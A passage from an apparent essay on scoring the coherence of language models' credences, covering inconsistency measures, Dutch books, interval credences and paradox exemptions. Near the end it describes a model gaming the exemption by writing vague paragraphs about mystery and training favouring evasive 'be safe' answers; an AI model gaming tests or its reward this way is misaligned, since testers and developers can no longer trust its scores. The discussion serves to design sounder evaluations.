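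A tester who has Knight's number can therefore replace the count with a better rule, which penalises a set of yes answers only when that number is below the threshold for saying yes. This rule does not penalise the author, but it does penalise the model that promised 100 people a place. That model would also fail Makinson's second criterion, because it loses nothing by giving up beliefs that were already improbable.

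*A Tutorial Introduction to the Logic of Parametric Probability* (2012) shows how to calculate the score by linear programming, a method for finding the best value under a list of constraints. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) gives a quicker way to find a lower limit. Six lists of successful applicants are enough to include all 100 people at least once. If each list has a probability of 1/6, every applicant has at least a 1/6 chance of being successful, so the score is at least 1/6, or about 0.167.

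Rafiee Rad also uses Knight's measure to limit a conflict's effects to the statements involved. If two sources disagree about one statement and agree about another, the disputed statement and its negation each drop to 0.5, while the agreed statement can stay at 1. A penalty based on this method would not change answers unrelated to the conflict.

### Measuring the distance from coherence

De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* gives the example of a gambler with a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. She will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads and $60 for one that pays $100 on tails, so she loses $20 whatever happens. With the same credences and tickets ten times as large, she would lose $200, so the loss alone does not measure how incoherent she is. Filbry and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only whether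 a Dutch book exists. The alternative is to divide the loss by the size of the bets. Dividing by the largest prize gives 0.2, and dividing by the sum of the prizes gives 0.1.

Moving her credences to the nearest coherent ones, 0.5 and 0.5, takes a total change of 0.2 and a largest single change of 0.1, which match her two loss figures. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that the loss per largest prize always equals the smallest possible total change, and the loss per sum of prizes always equals the smallest possible value of the largest change. Someone who finds bets an odd way to judge opinions about consciousness can therefore read the same score as the amount by which the opinions need to move to become coherent.

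The two versions treat multiple unrelated conflicts differently. If a model gives 0.6 to each of ten claims and 0.6 to each of their negations, the total change is 2, but the largest change is 0.1, the same as for one conflict. Julia Staffel, a philosopher who works on degrees of incoherence, argues that a measure of overall incoherence should reflect all ten conflicts, so she prefers the total.

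This matters for the penalties proposed in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which need no answer key. The simplest is the score used in the stock-return test, the profit a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of at most $1. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this profit is zero exactly when the credences are coherent, so a model that scores zero cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers. But capping the total stake makes this the largest-change version, so a model that repaired nine of its ten conflicts would receive the same penalty as before. Capping each bet at $1 instead would penalize the total change.

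Andrews also recommends comparing answers only within a fixed role. This is good advice for philosophy, because a model that argues as a Kantian in one conversation and as a utilitarian in another has not contradicted itself.

Neither kind of credence penalty would penalize the preface author, but neither would encourage her answer. Coherence doesn't determine whether the claims in the book are independent, so an author with a credence of 0.99 in each of the 300 claims can coherently have any credence from 0.01 to 1 that the book contains an error. A model that wrongly gave 0.01 would pass unless the tester also asked how the claims were related.

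Staffel measures incoherence partly because people cannot be perfectly coherent, and she wants to explain how they can come closer to coherence or fall further from it. Boris Babic has objected that a small incoherence can become large when a person learns something. Suppose an infection has only two forms, bacterial and viral, and nobody has both. A doctor has a credence of 0.015 that a patient is infected and 0.01 that he has each form. Her credences are almost coherent, since moving each by less than 0.002 would repair them. Then a blood test proves that the patient is infected. If she updates in the usual way, dividing her credence in each form by 0.015, she now gives 0.67 to each, and the repair needed is 100 times as large.

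How incoherent someone becomes therefore depends partly on luck, because a negative test would not have done this harm. Despite this objection, moving to the nearest coherent credences still improves accuracy, but a low score now doesn't guarantee a low score later. A model's incoherence can grow in the same way whenever a user asks it to suppose something it considers unlikely. A tester can reduce this risk by also asking for conditional credences, such as how likely the bacterial form is if the patient is infected.

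### What small checks miss

All these calculations depend on knowing which combinations of statements could be true. With *n* unrelated statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, which for the author's 300 claims is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Andrews's calculation is quick relative to the number of combinations, but that helps little when there are this many. Better methods can skip many combinations in favourable cases, but Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so anyone can quickly verify a suitable proof that a set of credences is coherent, but no known method can find one quickly in every large case.

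*Probabilistic and Non-Monotonic Inference* (2013) argues that we have reason to hold yes-or-no beliefs, even inconsistent ones, because nobody can calculate with a probability for every possible state of the world. It concedes that probabilities are better for ten measurements that each have a 25 per cent chance of error, where the chance that all ten are right is under 6 per cent. But if models also need yes-or-no beliefs to reason efficiently, a penalty on credences cannot entirely replace a test of yes-or-no answers.

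In practice testers check small groups of statements, and they can miss a large conflict even if they check every such group. Suppose a model is asked in separate conversations about 30 rival theories of consciousness, at most one of which can be right, and gives each a credence of 0.1. The credences add up to 3, but any ten of them add up to only 1 and pass, so a tester would have to look at 11 together to find the conflict. A tester who knew that all 30 theories were rivals could add up the credences, but recognising which statements belong together is often the hard part.

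Small checks can also mislead a person about what to repair. In another of De Bona's examples, one doctor says that at least 60 per cent of patients with a disease have both of two symptoms. A second says that at least 50 per cent have the first symptom without the other, and a third says that at most 80 per cent have the first symptom, with or without the second. The first two doctors conflict because their figures add up to 110 per cent. If they settle on 50 per cent each, their claims are consistent with each other but imply that every patient has the first symptom, which contradicts the third doctor. The smallest overall repair changes all three figures by ten points, to 50, 40 and 90 per cent.

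Training on small groups of statements does not reliably make larger groups more coherent either. Dragonevskiy trained models only on pairs of statements, then tested them on groups of three that included an "and" statement. Average incoherence on these groups barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 after. It fell more clearly on groups of three that compared sizes or ages.

A more promising approach is to search for conflicts instead of checking groups at random. Dragonevskiy trained a small program to bet against a model, giving it four real and four fake opportunities for a guaranteed profit at a time, all unlabelled. The program learned to place 75 per cent of its stakes on the real ones, up from about half. Andrews similarly suggests having a second model propose questions based on the first model's past failures. Such a search can find more conflicts, but it can never prove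 that none remain.

### Stating a range

Interval credences let a model avoid claiming precision it doesn't have. Under a condition from the statistician Peter Walley, the ranges must contain at least one set of coherent credences. A model that gives a claim 0.7 to 0.9 and its negation 0.4 to 0.6 fails, because even the lowest values add up to 1.1. If it lowers the bottom of the first range to 0.5, it passes, because both ranges then include 0.5 and those two values add up to 1. Dragonevskiy says that a wide range expresses honest ignorance if it contains coherent credences, but that ranges containing none are incoherent however wide they are.

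Someone might have a credence of 0.99 to 1 in each of the claims about the two ends of the short sorites. If she gives the general premise 0.1 to 0.9, the lower bounds of her three ranges add up to 2.08 and she fails. If she gives it 0 to 0.9, they add up to 1.98 and she passes. The test is too lenient here, because her other two answers imply that her credence in the premise cannot exceed 0.02. A tester can calculate such limits by linear programming, and could show them to the model without penalizing it.

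The main weakness of ranges is that a model can answer "0 to 1" to every question. Dragonevskiy conjectures that penalties on questions with known answers would keep each range about as wide as the evidence warrants, but he has not tested this, and open philosophical questions have no known answers. Rewarding narrow ranges directly would push the model towards false precision on open questions, which ranges are supposed to prevent.

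Andrews's other penalties score choices, which could help detect empty answers. In one, the model repeatedly divides a budget among tickets that pay out in different circumstances, and the penalty is zero if a single set of credences and a single attitude to money could explain all its choices. If a model claimed total ignorance but always bet heavily on one side, its bets would contradict its claim. The standard version also penalises a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which someone with wide ranges of credence may reasonably have. Andrews acknowledges this problem and points to weaker requirements that allow the preference.

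### The logic inside the scorer

The small-set, credence and interval penalties fail for the liar sentence, L, if the scorer uses classical logic. Such a scorer allows only a credence of 0 in the truth rule's instance for L, so it treats the truth rule as the only source of the inconsistency.

Under the small-set penalty, a model that accepts the truth rule is therefore penalized at any threshold. The credence penalty allows only a credence of 0 in the rule, so a model that gives it 0.6 is off by 0.6. The interval penalty allows a model to answer "0 to 1", but it would still penalize a model that agreed with Field. Such a model would give the truth rule a range near 1 and excluded middle for L a range that stopped below 1, and both ranges would be penalized.

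Replacing classical logic with Priest's LP would make the penalty too lenient. In LP any statement may be both true and false, so every set of yes answers built with "and", "or" and "not" could be true together. The scorer could then never penalize a model for saying yes to both "Insects are conscious" and its negation. *An Approach to Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning About Probability* uses a paraconsistent logic to reason from conflicting statements about probability. That may stop one conflict from spreading to other answers, but a tester still has to decide what probability a sentence like L should have.

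Testers would do better to put the logic into the question. They can ask whether the truth rule has exceptions if classical logic is correct, and whether some classical principle fails if the rule has no exceptions. Williamson, Field and Priest could all answer yes to both. Testers can then score whether the model understands what each solution gives up, and leave the choice between solutions unscored. The credence penalty should also exclude sentences about the model's own confidence, like the one about Alice, because every answer to them undermines itself.

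### Exempting what the model acknowledges

Of the five designs, only an exemption for acknowledged inconsistencies lets someone openly accept both classical logic and the truth rule while looking for a solution. It applies Harman's advice and reverses Ryan's requirement, which excused an inconsistency only until the person noticed it.

A model could try to avoid the penalty by calling any conflict a paradox. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.9 to the claim that insects are conscious and 0.9 to its negation. It could fix the mistake by thinking harder, or it could write a paragraph about how mysterious consciousness is. If both earn the same score, training may well favour the paragraph, just as it led the models in *Self-CTRL* to answer "be safe". If another model judged whether the paragraph was convincing, the first model would mostly learn to write convincing paragraphs.

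Evidence of good faith should therefore be something a tester can check. The model should list the conflicting statements, and removing any one of them should restore consistency, except when one statement, such as the truth rule for L, is contradictory by itself. The model should also derive the conflict from principles it accepts elsewhere. It can do this for L in a few lines, and a program can verify the proof. It can't do this for insects, because nothing it accepts about other animals implies both that insects are conscious and that they are not.

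Its behaviour should also fit what it says. A model that sincerely regards the liar paradox as unsolved should mention the conflict in a new conversation about the truth rule, before anyone points it out. It should also reason as Harman advised. To check this, a tester could offer it the proof that the moon is made of cheese and see whether it treats the conclusion as supported, then ask about a witness's testimony and see whether it still uses the truth rule as usual.

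The most informative test would mix real paradoxes with false ones, meaning puzzles with a definite but well-hidden fault, such as a division by zero in a proof that 1 equals 2. The liar paradox has no agreed solution, but the tester knows that the false paradoxes aren't open problems, and so can count how often the model claims an exemption it doesn't deserve. Both the false paradoxes and the versions of the real ones would have to be new, or the model could learn to claim an exemption whenever it sees the words "heap" and "liar". The tester should also keep some of these tests out of training so that the model can't adapt to them.

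Deducting a small amount from the score for each exemption, say 0.1, would add Makinson's second criterion. The model in the free-will example would accept the deduction, because even its best repair lowers its expected score by 0.24. So would a model in the preface author's position, where the best repair lowers the expected score by 0.90. A model with coherent credences would never accept the deduction to keep a contradictory pair of yes answers. If its credences are 0.7 and 0.3, changing the second answer to no raises that answer's expected score from 0.3 to 0.7.

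The charge fails when the credences themselves are wrong. If a model gives 0.9 to both sides of the question about insects, its expected loss from changing either answer is 0.8, so a charge of 0.1 would not lead it to correct the mistake. The developer should therefore apply a credence penalty as well, and allow exemptions from it only with a checked derivation. The preface and the long sorites need no such exemption, so the model would have to justify only the few conflicts that remain in its credences, and people could read those justifications themselves.
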